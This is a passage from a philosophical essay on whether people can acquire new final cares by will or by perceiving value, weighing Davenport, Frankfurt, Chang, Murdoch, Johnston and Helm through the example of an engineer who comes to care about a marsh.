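Davenport thinks people can commit themselves to something because it is worth committing to, even if nothing they already wanted favoured it. On his projective account, the engineer's wish to protect the marsh comes from her committing to it, so we needn't look for some form of that wish before June. If he is right, premise 2 of the bootstrapping objection is false, because her reason was the marsh's value, not something she already cared about.

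### Filling a lack and setting an end

In *Will as Commitment and Resolve*, Davenport argues that the will can generate motives. Many philosophers of action instead limit the will to weighing options, forming intentions and trying to carry them out, and hold that a person's motives come from elsewhere. Davenport says that the motives the will generates differ in structure from "prepurposive" desires, the ones a person has before she sets herself any purpose.

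Hunger is a desire to fill a lack, and it goes away once the person has eaten. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates treats love similarly, arguing that people desire what they lack. Davenport calls this model of motivation "erosiac", after the Greek *eros*, and associates it with eudaimonism, the view that people pursue everything for the sake of their own happiness or flourishing. On his faculty page, *Dr. John J. Davenport*, he contrasts this passive attraction to ends with the active projection of new ones.

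According to Davenport's dissertation, *Self and Will* (1998), projected motives don't aim to fill a lack, and people project ends on grounds other than their own well-being. One such ground is that pursuing an end can be meaningful whether or not one achieves it. The engineer might think the marsh worth fighting for even if the county is almost certain to win. Davenport finds the idea of projected motives in thinkers as different as the medieval theologian Duns Scotus and Hannah Arendt, and he treats Kant's motive of duty as only one form of such motivation.

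Davenport thinks eudaimonists can't fully explain virtue, the sense of duty, devotion to other people or radical evil. Virtue is perhaps the clearest case, because someone who helps a friend in order to complete her own life seems to have the wrong motive, and she may not even succeed. In an interview with Marshall, in *Autonomy, Kierkegaard, Global Politics*, he says that self-actualisation is mostly a by-product of caring about goods beyond oneself for their own sake.

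A follower of Aristotle can answer that a friend's good may be part of one's own happiness rather than a means to it. But even if Davenport wins that argument, he hasn't refuted the Humean. Roberta, who saw the film about the textile workers, may always have wanted other people not to suffer. That desire doesn't aim at filling a lack in her, but Sinhababu still counts it as one she had before the film.

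Davenport distinguishes motives that aim to fill a lack from those that don't, and motives that come over a person from those she generates herself. A motive can come over a person without aiming to fill a lack. For example, a father's love for his newborn daughter needn't aim to fill any lack in him, but he didn't set himself to love her. Davenport's criticism of eudaimonism supports the first distinction, but he needs the second to reject premise 2.

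His better evidence for the second is what people do when their motivation weakens. He told Marshall that the will combines, strengthens, sustains and alters motives while a person forms intentions and tries to act on them. Suppose that after nine days of rain the engineer is sick of the marsh. She gets up at five anyway, reads her notes on the snipe, and by the weekend is keen again. It is natural to say that she sustained her interest by her own effort.

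But by August she already has an interest to keep alive, so a Humean can say that she made the effort because she wanted to stay interested. People often sustain their motives, which gives some support to the idea that motivation is partly under a person's control. It doesn't show that anyone can make themselves start caring about something for its own sake without relying on an earlier desire.

### Guidance without an earlier desire

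In *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, Davenport argues that people can grasp values and norms and let these guide them rationally in setting new final ends. The values need not already motivate a person through her natural desires or standing commitments.

In the engineer's case, the process might start when she learns that the marsh has regulated its own water for thousands of years and judges that this makes it worth protecting. The judgement doesn't connect with anything she wants, but she takes it as a reason and begins to act as someone who cared about the marsh would. She stops calling it "the site", stays late at the gauges, and writes to the county. Through these efforts she generates a motive she didn't have before, and by September she cares about the marsh.

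Familiar examples of this kind of guidance are hard to find. A score guides a pianist's fingers without making her want to play, but she sat down because she already wanted to. Evidence can guide a person to a belief she had no earlier desire to hold, but the evidence itself produces the belief. For Davenport, seeing the value doesn't produce the care, because the person still has to commit herself.

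Under Davenport's second condition, the value need not already move the engineer through her existing desires and commitments, but it might still move her in another way. Seeing the marsh's worth might itself attract her, and her will might then take up and strengthen that attraction. This is easier to believe, but it makes perception largely responsible for her new care. On a stricter reading, she sees the value and remains unmoved until she commits herself. The stricter reading fits better with Davenport's contrast between projection and passive attraction, but it also needs more defense.

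Davenport thinks Frankfurt came close to the idea of projection in a couple of early essays but missed it because Williams's Humean sympathies influenced him. Davenport told Marshall that his own account settles the debate over external reasons in favour of such reasons, but this claims too much. If people can project ends, someone could act on a reason that none of her motives supported, and Williams would be wrong to think that external reasons could never explain an action. But a follower of Williams will deny that people can project ends, and describing the power doesn't show that people have it.

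A follower of Williams might instead say that the engineer's motivational set includes the power to project ends, so her reason was internal. This would barely weaken Davenport's position. Good eyesight helps explain why someone believes it is raining, but it isn't her reason for believing it. Likewise, the engineer's power to commit herself would help explain how she came to care about the marsh, but she wouldn't mention it if asked why the marsh was worth caring about.

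### Would a will without fixed cares be empty?

Frankfurt holds that a person can direct her own life only if there are some things she can't help caring about. Davenport answers two arguments for this. One is that a person who could will anything would have no settled character to base her choices on, so her will would be empty. The other is that her choices would be arbitrary, since nothing about her would favour one over another. Davenport notices a parallel with Michael Sandel's criticism of John Rawls. Sandel describes a person who faces so many demands and desires that she can't tell where her identity ends and the world begins.

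Frankfurt's arguments seem to leave two possibilities. Either a person chooses on the basis of cares she can't give up, or she chooses on no basis. Davenport proposes a third, choosing on the basis of values she can recognise. Suppose the engineer could give up any of her cares, including her love for her sister. She might still see that a marsh is worth more trouble than a rubbish skip, and this would give her a basis for choosing between them.

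Such a person is limited in what it makes sense for her to choose, but not in what she is able to choose. Davenport distinguishes *rational* commitment to a norm from *volitional* commitment to it. Kant, Locke and Rousseau thought that choosing to be a slave was irrational, though not psychologically impossible, because a person who chose it would be rejecting the freedom that gave her choice its authority. Similarly, a democratic legislature that votes to enslave people undermines its own authority, but legislatures have done it. Someone can therefore be rationally committed to respecting freedom simply by being a person, and still fail to commit her will to it.

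Davenport partly accepts the worry about emptiness. He mentions a young man who is disoriented because he has lost confidence in any values that could ground a choice. This young man does seem unable to choose well. But he needs to recover his confidence that some things are worth choosing, and finding out what he can't help loving may not restore it. Davenport doubts that Frankfurt could accept this version of the argument, since Frankfurt thinks things become important to people because they care about them.

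Another of Davenport's examples is a man who cares above all about remaining spontaneous and avoiding commitments to any particular person or goal. He finds it unthinkable to give up this way of life, so by Frankfurt's standard he has a volitional necessity, and his loyalty to it looks like integrity. Davenport thinks the best objection to him is that his project isn't worthwhile, but Frankfurt has no objective standard of worth to support that objection. Wolf makes a similar complaint about people who love silly things, though this man's devotion also keeps him from loving much else.

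Davenport also questions Frankfurt's evidence. Frankfurt describes American officers who were ordered to launch nuclear missiles, believed that the order wasn't a drill, and refused to carry it out. He thinks such people have reached the limits of their wills. Davenport suggests that they may only have found launching much harder to go through with than they expected, especially since they couldn't be certain that the United States was under attack. Similarly, the engineer who puts down her pen instead of signing the order for the pumps may still have been able to sign it.

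On Davenport's reading, even real volitional necessities come in two strengths. Frankfurt describes a mother who tries to give up her child for the child's own good and finds that she can't. She can oppose her love but not overcome it. A stronger necessity would prevent her from intending anything meant to weaken her love, or anything she knew would endanger it. But Davenport allows that she could still do something she expected to weaken it as a side effect. If the engineer's love of marshes were this strong, she couldn't take a pill to get rid of it, but she could move to a desert to look after her sister, knowing that after a few years she would probably care less about marshes.

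Davenport concludes that the mere possibility of his account is enough to defeat Frankfurt's arguments. Frankfurt claims that without necessary cares a person's choices *must* be arbitrary, and one coherent alternative would refute that. But Frankfurt would deny that Davenport's account is possible, because he thinks nobody can recognise an important difference without relying on what she already loves. He would say that the engineer without fixed cares couldn't see that the marsh was worth more trouble than the skip. Davenport's reply to the charge of arbitrariness therefore assumes the point in dispute, that people can recognise value before they care.

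The bootstrapping objection doesn't depend on who is right about necessary cares. Perhaps everyone needs a few loves she can't give up, and the engineer's love for her sister is one of hers. She could still have set herself the further end of protecting the marsh.

### Why this end and not another?

Suppose an orchard across the county is also under threat, and the engineer knows it is as worth protecting as the marsh. Neither moves her at first, but she then commits to the marsh. Its value doesn't explain why she chose it over the equally valuable orchard, and neither do her earlier desires, since none of them favoured the marsh. A defender of blindness will suspect that her commitment simply happened, and that Davenport calls it an act of will without explaining it.

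*Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* distinguishes what makes a choice intelligible from a complete contrastive explanation, which is a full account of why a person chose one option *over* another. Davenport accepts that a commitment needs considerations that justify it, but not that they must rule out every alternative. Everyday choices support him. Suppose a hungry woman takes one of two identical tins of soup from a shelf. She has a reason to take that tin, because it contains soup, and her choice is intelligible even though she has no reason to take it rather than the other one.

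This is a good answer to the question about the orchard. Premise 1 requires only that something make the marsh worth caring about in the engineer's view, and the marsh's age could do that even if the orchard is just as old.

The answer is less satisfying when the alternative is doing nothing. The woman in the shop is already moved by hunger to take a tin, and only the choice between tins is left to chance. On the stricter reading of Davenport's account, nothing yet moves the engineer to protect anything. Her colleague agrees that the marsh is valuable but doesn't commit to protecting it. If both recognise the same value, and neither has a desire that favours protecting the marsh, its value doesn't explain why only she committed to doing so.

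Davenport could point to ways people differ other than in what they want. He told Marshall that authenticity includes an original response to universally significant goods, given one's own character and situation, and that people need to be attuned to their own potential as well as to values in the world. The engineer understands drainage, has the survey data and will be there when the pumps arrive. These facts give her a special reason to protect the marsh, and she doesn't care about them for their own sake. Similarly, when a passenger collapses on a plane, a doctor has a reason to stand up that other passengers lack, whether or not she feels like it.

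This explains why the engineer might be better suited to the marsh than to the orchard, but her colleague has the same training and reads the same gauges. Some other differences between them would be relevant, but Davenport doesn't think these have to determine what each of them chooses. He thinks people have *leeway*, meaning that a person can sometimes choose otherwise even if everything up to the moment of choice is the same. On this view, the engineer could also have gone home at five, as her colleague did.

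### The problem of luck

Libertarians believe that people make free choices that earlier events don't determine, and luck is one of the oldest problems for their view. Peter van Inwagen illustrates it by imagining that God repeatedly returns the world to its state just before a choice and lets events run again. Suppose God does this a thousand times with the evening in June when the engineer first commits herself to the marsh. In 600 of the replays she commits, and in 400 she goes home. Up to the choice, her thoughts, character and history are the same in every replay. Nothing about her seems to explain why she commits in one and goes home in another, so it looks like luck that she came to care about the marsh.

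Davenport replies that the demand for a complete explanation relies on a version of the principle of sufficient reason, the principle that everything has an explanation. He thinks this version will appeal only to people who are already compatibilists, who hold that free choices can be fully determined. He also says that Frankfurt can't rely on the general problem of luck alone, but has to show that certain kinds of leeway damage a person's ability to govern herself.

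Davenport is right that a libertarian needn't accept the principle that everything has a complete explanation, but the critic doesn't need it. The critic can still object that if nothing about the engineer settled whether she committed, she didn't control whether she did.

Robert Kane, another libertarian, replies that in a hard choice a person may be trying to do two incompatible things at once, each for reasons of her own. Whichever she does, she has succeeded at something she was trying to do, so her action isn't an accident in the way a slip of the pen is. If the engineer signs the order, she does it to pay off her house, and if she refuses, she does it for the sake of the marsh.

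Kane's answer works well for September, when she wants both things, but it fits June less easily. On the stricter reading of Davenport, she isn't yet moved to protect the marsh at all in June, so she is making no effort toward protecting it that could succeed. She would first have to begin making one, and the critic is asking how that effort would begin.

Davenport also describes projection as a process distinct from an instant decision, but spreading the commitment out doesn't remove the luck and may even magnify it. The engineer recommits herself many times over the summer, so her new care doesn't depend entirely on any single evening. But each effort also makes the next one easier. If she happens to go out one wet morning in June, and in another replay happens to stay in bed, her commitment by September could be very different in the two histories.

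Still, luck is mainly a problem about control, while the bootstrapping objection is about whether the new care makes sense as a response to a reason. In the 600 replays where the engineer commits herself, she can say that she did it because the marsh is ancient and the snipe nest there. That reason is still intelligible even though she goes home in the other 400.

Projection doesn't require leeway either. Suppose that, given her history and character, the engineer was certain to commit herself once she saw the marsh's worth. Its worth, rather than anything she already cared about, could still have been her reason. Davenport wants leeway in order to explain how people can be deeply responsible for their own characters. He finds it highly counterintuitive that, for Frankfurt, a person's attitudes can have full authority for her even if someone implanted them directly. A reader who doesn't believe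 in undetermined choices could reject the leeway requirement and keep the rest of his theory.

She would then have to say what about the engineer made the commitment certain. If it was something the engineer cared about, that would support the defender of proto-cares. If it was only a disposition to commit herself to marshes, it would explain why she changed but would not be her reason for changing. Davenport could accept that, provided that the disposition worked through her seeing the marsh's worth and would not have committed her to the skip just as readily.

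### Commitments that create reasons

Ruth Chang gives the will a different part in what people have reason to do. She is interested in choices that the existing reasons don't settle. Suppose the engineer can't say that either the marsh or the orchard is more worth protecting. The two still may not be exactly equal in value. If they were, planting a few more rare apple trees would make the orchard the better choice, but that might not be enough. Chang calls such options "on a par".

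Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can give herself a new reason to choose one by putting her will behind it. She calls such reasons will-based, and contrasts them with given reasons, which don't depend on the person's will. Given reasons take priority, so the engineer can't make the skip the right thing to save by committing herself to it, because the given reasons already favour the marsh. But if the marsh and the orchard are on a par, committing to the marsh can make it the one she has most reason to protect.

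Davenport holds that the engineer's commitment creates a motive but that the reason was there before, while Chang holds that the commitment itself creates a reason. That new reason comes too late to have been the engineer's reason for committing, so it can't answer the bootstrapping objection. The given reasons might answer it, since they already made the marsh worth choosing, but then Chang must assume, as Davenport does, that the engineer could respond to them before she cared.

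Chang better explains what happens afterwards. By September, the engineer shouldn't exchange the marsh for the orchard just because someone points out that the orchard would do as well. She also seems to have a reason to risk her contract that her colleague lacks, although the marsh is no more valuable for her than for him. Both facts are puzzling if value alone supplies reasons, but Chang can explain them by saying that the engineer's commitment has added a reason.

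### Bratman's objection

The idea that a commitment can add a reason invites the other objection that philosophers call bootstrapping. Suppose we could put numbers on the engineer's reasons, with a total of 51 for saving the marsh and 49 for signing the order. She judges correctly that she ought to save the marsh, but she is tired of arguing with the county and forms the intention to sign. If that intention counted as a further reason with a weight of 3, the total for signing would rise to 52, and she would now be right to sign only because she had given in.

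Michael Bratman used weak-willed decisions of this kind to argue that intentions don't generally give people new reasons to carry them out. John Broome makes a similar point about honest mistakes. Someone miscounts the reasons for and against going to Paris and decides to go. Before she buys a ticket or tells anyone, she notices the error. She should change her mind, but if her intention were itself a reason to go, and the other reasons were nearly balanced, she ought to go anyway.

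One reply is that both arguments generalise from defective intentions. One person formed hers through weakness of will and the other through bad arithmetic. A promise made at gunpoint doesn't bind, but nobody concludes from this that promises never do. The Paris case also has another explanation. Noticing her mistake gives the traveller a strong reason to reconsider, and she can't properly reconsider while treating the trip as settled. She has to drop the intention, and she then loses any reason it gave her. When a person has deliberated well and the options are closely matched, it is less strange to think that her decision could give her a reason.

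This reply shows that Bratman and Broome haven't proved their general claim, but not that sound intentions provide reasons. A critic can say that the defective cases only make it easier to see that making up one's mind never improves the option one has chosen. Chang is in a stronger position than someone who thinks that all sound intentions create reasons, because she holds that commitments create them only where the given reasons leave the choice open, which they don't in the example with the numbers.

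Davenport doesn't need the reply to defend his main claim. On his account, the marsh is worth protecting before the engineer commits herself, and her commitment doesn't add to its worth. If she committed herself to the skip, it would still be worthless and she would have made a mistake. He told Marshall that people's commitments get their authority from goods that they don't create by fiat. When the engineer is deciding whether to give up her contract, she can cite the marsh as her reason and doesn't need to cite her decision in its favour.

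He still has to explain why she now has more reason than her colleague to protect it. Part of the explanation may be that other people have come to rely on her, or that several months of her work would go to waste. These are new facts about the world that a bare intention wouldn't create. If they aren't enough, he could accept something like Chang's will-based reasons for choices between worthy ends. Bratman's objection would then apply to the extra reason she acquired by committing herself, but not to her original reason for doing so, which is the only one that matters for premise 2.

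That first reason assumes that the engineer recognised the marsh's worth while it still did not move her. An auctioneer can recognise the merits of a painting in a style that does not move him, but if he suddenly decided to devote his life to it, his decision would need some further explanation. If the engineer recognised the marsh's worth only in that way, her commitment looks like a leap. If she recognised it more vividly, so that committing herself seemed natural, she had probably begun to be moved already, and her will may have done little more than keep her from turning away.

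## Can seeing that something has value make a person care about it?

Davenport's engineer sees that the marsh is worth protecting and then commits herself to protecting it. According to the discovery account, she doesn't need the commitment in order to care about the marsh. Seeing what is good about it is enough, much as looking out the window is enough to make someone believe that it is raining. If that is right, premise 2 is false, and the will needs no special power to set new ends. But people can see rain regardless of what they care about, and it is less clear that someone who feels nothing for marshes can see the worth of one.

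### Looking at something other than oneself

The best-known version of the account comes from the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she complains that philosophers concentrate on moments of choice and ignore what people do between them. Much of the time, she thinks, people see the world through worry, resentment and daydreams about themselves. *Attention*, a term she takes from Simone Weil, is the effort to look patiently and justly at something else. Someone who attends well enough will often have little left to decide when the time comes to choose.

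One of Murdoch's examples is learning Russian. The language has a structure that the student didn't make and can't change, and she gains nothing by pretending to know a verb she doesn't know. The work is slow and she may never finish it, but through it she gradually discovers something that exists independently of her, and she may come to love it. She may have enrolled to get a better job, but that motive wouldn't explain why a clumsy translation of Chekhov pains her ten years later.

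In another example, Murdoch describes a woman who feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but common, noisy and childish, though she behaves so correctly that nobody would guess it. The woman admits to herself that she is snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. Over time, her daughter-in-law comes to seem refreshingly simple rather than common, and youthful rather than childish. Murdoch adds that the daughter-in-law may have emigrated or died in the meantime, so the change can't be in how the woman treats her.

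The mother-in-law was trying to see the young woman accurately, not to love her, and her feelings changed as a result. She looked again because of things she already cared about, such as being fair and presumably her son. But a fair second look could have confirmed that her daughter-in-law was tiresome, so these concerns didn't determine what she would find. They put her in a position to see, much as pride in accurate work did for the engineer. A sceptic may suspect that she wanted peace in the family and talked herself into a kinder view. Murdoch recognises that this can happen, and the best check is probably whether the kinder view still fits further facts about the young woman.

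J. David Velleman builds on Murdoch in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), where he describes love as an arresting awareness of a person's value. It is arresting because it suspends the emotional defences that people usually keep up against one another. The lover may then want to help the other person or be near him, but Velleman thinks these desires follow from love and are not love itself. Every person has this value as a rational being, and Kant called it dignity. Anything with a price has an equivalent that could replace it, but appreciating someone's dignity partly means seeing that nothing could take his place.

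Marshes aren't rational beings, so Velleman's theory doesn't apply to them directly. But a similar theory would explain why the engineer won't accept an equally fine orchard in exchange, and it wouldn't need a separate act of commitment to explain why she cares. The difficulty is that "arresting awareness" describes both noticing a value and being gripped by it, and the discovery account needs the noticing to explain why she is gripped.

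### Feeling as a way of seeing

In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) argues that people notice some values only through affect, by which he means being struck by how appealing or repellent something is. He has in mind very specific values, often ones we have no word for, such as the particular way one stretch of water is desolate at dawn. He thinks someone who had never been moved by such things would have no idea of them, just as someone who had never seen cherry red would know little about it.

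Johnston supports this with a case adapted from Warren Quinn. A man has a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, though he doesn't want to open the doors and has no interest in how the knobs feel. The urge may be strong enough to move him, but it makes no sense to him. Johnston then argues that adding what other theories say is missing doesn't help. One addition is a judgment that the action is good in some way. But someone who thinks he ought to gain weight can force down his fifth protein bar of the day and still wonder why on earth he is doing it. Another is discomfort in the urge and pleasure in satisfying it, but that only makes it more like compulsive hand-washing. A third is approval of the urge. A professor with an urge to shout obscenities in department meetings could approve of it because it makes colleagues wary of him, and still find the shouting absurd. All these people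 lack any sense that what they are doing is appealing.

Frankfurt distinguished caring from compulsion by asking whether the person would want to be rid of the attitude. The professor is a problem for this test because he wouldn't want to be rid of his urge, yet it still looks like a compulsion. So the discovery theorist can accept premise 1, that a final care requires something to make its object seem worth caring about, and say that affect does this.

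Johnston also describes a lecturer who is teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time. Halfway through the term, he hears his own words as if they were a stranger's. The students are enjoying the class, and he sincerely believes the subject is good for them, but he feels nothing and has to force himself to go on. His belief that the lecture is valuable gives him a motive to finish it but doesn't restore its appeal.

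Bramble, in *Evaluative Beliefs First*, defends nearly the opposite order. He thinks that any creature with desires wants only one thing for its own sake, that things go better rather than worse. Every other desire combines this one with a belief that something would be good in some way. The engineer wants the marsh to survive because she wants things to go well and believes that its survival would be good. Bramble argues that this explains why pleasure and pain are the first things humans care about and the only things most animals ever care about. It also explains why only creatures capable of sophisticated thought, such as certain monks, learn to be indifferent to them. If desire depends on evaluative belief, we should expect this pattern, because the most obvious evaluative truths are that pleasure is good and pain is bad. He thinks animals hold these beliefs only in a hazy form.

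He could say that the lecturer still wants to give the lecture but doesn't feel like it. On his view, feeling like doing something means vividly anticipating pleasure or relief from it, and people can want to go to the dentist without that. This seems right about wanting, but caring involves more. The engineer's colleague believes that the marsh is good, so on this account he wants it to survive, at least a little. But he doesn't dread the pumps or stay late at the gauges, as the engineer does. Even if evaluative beliefs come before desires, they don't explain this difference.

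Bramble's theory also rules out new final ends, since he counts every desire except the desire for the good as instrumental. On his view, a person can come to believe that a marsh is good in itself, but the belief moves her only because she has always desired the good. In effect, he gives everyone what the defender of proto-cares proposed, a general wish to care about worthwhile things, so the objection about the equally good orchard applies to his theory too.

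### Does the value have to be there already?

Projectivists deny that affect shows people anything. They might say that our ancestors avoided infection because rotting carcasses made them feel sick, and that people then came to think of the carcasses as disgusting in themselves. On this view, the engineer's delight makes a marsh seem lovely when it is neither lovely nor ugly. Johnston replies that the story about carcasses works equally well if our ancestors survived because they could detect what was disgusting regardless of how anyone felt about it.

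Johnston's main argument is about what happens when feelings fade. Someone who is revolted by the thought of injuring another person will be troubled if the revulsion starts to weaken, and will try to restore it. This makes sense to her because in feeling it she seemed to recognize something about injuring people that will still be true when the feeling is gone. If an urge to turn doorknobs faded, nothing about the urge would give her a reason to revive it. Frankfurt observed that people who care about something want to go on caring, and Johnston offers an explanation. A projectivist can answer that the wish to keep the feeling is just another attitude. Johnston expects some readers to call this a standoff, with some justification.

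The bootstrapping objection doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because premise 1 concerns only how things look to the agent. Even if the value people see in things comes from their feelings, a person can have a feeling about something before she cares about it. One morning's delight could make the marsh look precious to the engineer before she cared what happened to it. The bestowal account supported premise 2 by assuming that nothing looks important to a person until she cares about it. If a passing feeling can make something look important first, that argument fails.

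What the engineer attends to matters too. Johnston quotes Martin Buber's memory of stroking a horse on his grandparents' estate when he was eleven. One day it struck him how much fun the stroking was, and he became conscious of his own hand. He went on stroking, but the horse had become a source of pleasure to him, and the next day he felt that it had noticed the change. If the engineer mostly noticed how peaceful she felt at the marsh, and not the snipe, any other peaceful place would do as well.

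### The circle of emotion and care

In September, the engineer learns that the pumps will arrive on Monday, and she is filled with dread. Her colleague reads the same message and feels none. She feels dread because she cares about the marsh, so she can learn from that feeling how much the marsh matters only if she already cares about it. But on the discovery account, she came to care by seeing, through feeling, how much the marsh mattered. The account therefore seems circular, because it explains her care by a feeling she could have only if she already cared.

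This is a serious problem for fear, grief, hope and relief, which all depend on having something at stake, but less so for delight and awe. Murdoch describes looking out of a window, brooding over some injury to her pride, and noticing a hovering kestrel. For a moment she thinks of nothing else, and when she returns to her grievance it seems less important. Nothing suggests she had a previous stake in kestrels. Similarly, the engineer could delight in the drumming of a snipe's tail feathers without caring what happens to snipe.

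Johnston has such feelings in mind when he distinguishes affect from the emotions, which he says usually arise only after something has attracted or repelled a person. So the circle doesn't show that every feeling about a thing depends on caring about it. But Murdoch may not have cared about the kestrel once it had flown away. The discovery theorist still has to explain how a few moments of delight could lead to dread in September, and what the delight depended on.

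### Are people aware of value before they feel anything?

Some philosophers would break the circle by separating awareness of value from emotion. Jean Moritz Müller holds that emotions are ways of acknowledging values people are already aware of. A woman fears a dog because it strikes her as dangerous. The danger is her reason for being afraid, and she can't respond to a reason she isn't aware of. If this is true of emotions in general, the engineer could have been aware of the marsh's worth before she felt anything about it.

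Mitchell (2019), in *Pre-Emotional Awareness and the Content-Priority View*, asks what this earlier awareness could be and argues that it would normally have to be conscious. Fear of a cliff edge makes sense to the person who feels it because she has noticed that the edge is dangerous. It wouldn't make sense to her if her brain had only registered the danger unconsciously. This leaves three candidates, and he finds problems with each.

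The first is a judgement. But infants and animals have emotions, although they probably can't classify things as fearsome or disgusting. Someone could also feel an emotion for which she had no concept. Mitchell imagines Mary, who has spent her whole life in a grey room and is flown to the Grand Canyon at eighteen. She is overcome with awe without first judging that the canyon is awesome. Other emotions come before there is time to judge anything, as when Pauline, strolling by a canal with nothing particular on her mind, recoils from a rat that darts out in front of her.

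The second candidate is a kind of perception. A pilot checking that the runway is clear calmly looks at it with safety in mind. But nearly all perception involves practical concerns in this way, and the pilot's perception doesn't explain any particular emotion. If a car suddenly swerves towards a pedestrian, she certainly sees it as dangerous, but it is hard to find a calm perception of danger that came before her terror.

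The last candidate is a special feeling of value that isn't an emotion. Kevin Mulligan suggests that a joke can strike someone as funny without amusing him. Mitchell thinks such a person is mildly amused. He also says that if he told a friend the *Mona Lisa* struck him as beautiful but didn't move him, the friend would accuse him of not making sense.

Not all of this is convincing. A driver may brake before she realises she has seen something in the road, and later work out that she was responding to a child's ball. The pedestrian could similarly have registered the danger before feeling terror, without noticing which came first. And many tired tourists would understand what it is to find the *Mona Lisa* beautiful while feeling nothing. Mitchell could say that they are making an intellectual judgement, like a critic's. Perhaps they are, but then someone can recognise a value without emotion,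 at least by intellectual judgement.

A worse problem for the discovery account is that the awareness of value Müller describes may itself depend on caring. Mitchell reports that, on one version of the view, a person sees a thing under an aspect supplied by her own cares and concerns. The pedestrian sees the car as a threat because she is concerned for her safety. This explains fear well, but not how someone comes to care about something new. The engineer in May had no concern that would have made the marsh look precious, so the account is circular again, because awareness, like emotion, would require her to have a relevant concern already.

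Mitchell's own suggestion is more useful here. He thinks an emotion can respond to a thing and, in doing so, make a person aware of its value for the first time. Before the emotion, the person is aware only of the thing and its ordinary features. A man hears Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, is overcome with joy, and through that joy hears the music as joyous. On this view, the engineer sees the mist and hears the snipe, and her delight is her first awareness that the place is lovely. Mitchell admits that he has only sketched this view.

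If the engineer wasn't aware of the marsh's loveliness until she felt delighted, it can't have been her reason for feeling delighted. But the bootstrapping objection is about her reason for caring, not her reason for being delighted. People don't need a reason to see rain, and seeing it still gives them a reason to believe that it is raining. If delight works the same way, the engineer could be delighted for no reason and find a reason to care in what delighted her.

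### Martin learns to care about soccer

Helm argues in *Freedom of the Heart* that caring about something consists in a pattern of emotions and desires that all concern it, and that neither emotions nor cares come first. If the engineer cares about the marsh, she wants it to survive, fears for it when the pumps arrive and is angry with whoever ordered them. The pattern is rational, in that having feared the pumps, she ought to be relieved when they break down. If she felt nothing, we would wonder whether she had really been afraid for the marsh. The pattern also includes what she would feel in situations that never arise. A single emotion can't make up a care, and Helm calls an emotion abnormal if it fits into no pattern, partly because it isn't a response to anything the person cares about.

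This removes the circle from the account of what caring *is*. But we can still ask what supports a care while it is forming, just as the stones of a finished arch hold one another up but need scaffolding until the last one is in place. Helm answers with the story of Martin, a corporate executive who works long hours and often travels. Martin's wife tells him how disappointed the children are when he misses his son's school play or his daughter's soccer games. He remembers how important his own father was to him. He can see intellectually that he and his children are missing something, but he feels no great loss. He has already tried spending more time at home, and it was a chore. So he resolves to come to care about the things his children care about.

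Martin starts by going to his daughter's games, paying attention to how she plays and making himself respond as a keen parent would. He cheers when her team wins and complains about the referee. He imitates these responses by force of will, because he wants to respond as he thinks a good father should. Helm calls this want the mediating desire, since it stands between what happens on the field and what Martin does about it. With practice, the responses become habitual, but Martin is still pretending as long as he cheers in order to be a good father. The change is complete when his responses no longer depend on the mediating desire. A late rally by the other team then frightens him because his daughter might lose, without any thought of what fathers ought to feel. His fear is a real emotion, and when enough of his emotions and desires are like this, he cares about her soccer.

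Helm compares this with Pascal's advice to people who want to believe in God, which was to behave as if they already did. Pascal left the final step to divine grace. For Martin, the final step is the disappearance of the mediating desire, and Helm admits that nothing guarantees it. He doesn't try to say exactly how it happens, because it depends on many psychological and social factors. Martin's devotion to his job and other people's treatment of him may get in the way. He may also need to *feel* ashamed of being bored at the game, not just think he should be.

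Martin's effort clearly comes from something he already cares about, being a good father. If that were still his reason for caring about soccer at the end, premise 3 wouldn't apply to him. But once the mediating desire is gone, he no longer hopes for a win in order to be a good father. He is like Schmidtz's Kate, whose wish for a career led her to take up surgery but later stopped being her reason for pursuing it.

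It remains unclear what Martin's new reason is. Helm says that Martin now responds because the situation makes his emotion appropriate. But on Helm's account, a lost game makes disappointment appropriate because Martin cares about the games, and he cares about them only once the pattern exists, so until then a lost game gave him no reason to be disappointed. If there is nothing more to the explanation, his care would be a carefully arranged case of blindness, because he trained himself into it and the same training might have made him care about a rubbish skip.

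The discovery account can supply what is missing. To imitate the other parents, Martin has to watch his daughter for an hour every Saturday. He may notice that she keeps passing to a weaker player whom nobody else trusts, or that she is a better loser than he is. Murdoch would say that noticing such things changed him, and that the cheering only kept him on the touchline long enough to notice them. Helm could accept this, since he includes attention among the things Martin has to practise.

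The engineer never resolved to care about marshes, so she had no mediating desire to lose. But Helm's account also applies to her in June, when she had a few scattered feelings about the marsh and no settled pattern. By his standard, her first delight was abnormal, which is acceptable if it means only that she didn't care about the marsh yet. It can't mean that her delight was a response to nothing, because every pattern has to start from emotions felt before the pattern exists. Helm explains how such feelings can add up to a care, but he needs something like Johnston's affect to explain how they can be responses to the marsh.

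### Recognising a value and staying unmoved

An obvious difficulty for the discovery account is the colleague who agrees that the marsh is valuable but doesn't care about it. One reply is that he has never really seen its value. Kirwin, in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, describes going alone to films by Godard and Almodóvar in her twenties and loving them. She now prefers crime series, and it is as though she knows the films are good only because her past self told her so. Similarly, the colleague may know that the marsh is valuable only from hearing ecologists praise it.

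But the defender can't assume that everyone who is unmoved has failed to see the value. If being moved were the only evidence of having seen a value, no case could count against the account, and it would be uninformative in the same way as vague proto-cares. Johnston suggests a separate test. When people praise someone in general terms that would fit anybody, we suspect they haven't looked closely. A true admirer mentions particular details, sometimes including small flaws. If the colleague can say only that wetlands are important habitats, he probably hasn't seen what the engineer sees. If he can point out things she has missed, such as how the reeds change colour before rain, and still doesn't mind the pumps, he has seen the marsh at least as well as she has.

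Some people probably see that something has value without caring about it. Johnston himself allows that a jaded chess master might still understand a game deeply and describe a defence as beautiful after he has stopped caring about chess. The discovery account is therefore more plausible if it says only that the value a person sees can be her reason for caring, and allows that someone else can see the same value without coming to care.

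Velleman's account of love already has this form. He thinks that respect and love are responses to the same value. Respect, on his view, is the minimum everyone owes to everyone, while love is optional, since no one could be vulnerable to every person she meets. If people's responses to marshes are similar, the colleague must not treat the marsh as worthless, but he makes no mistake by not loving it. Perhaps he has a sick child and can't take on another worry. That would explain why the marsh didn't move him, without suggesting that the engineer had to care about something already in order to be moved by it.

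### Different people, different cares

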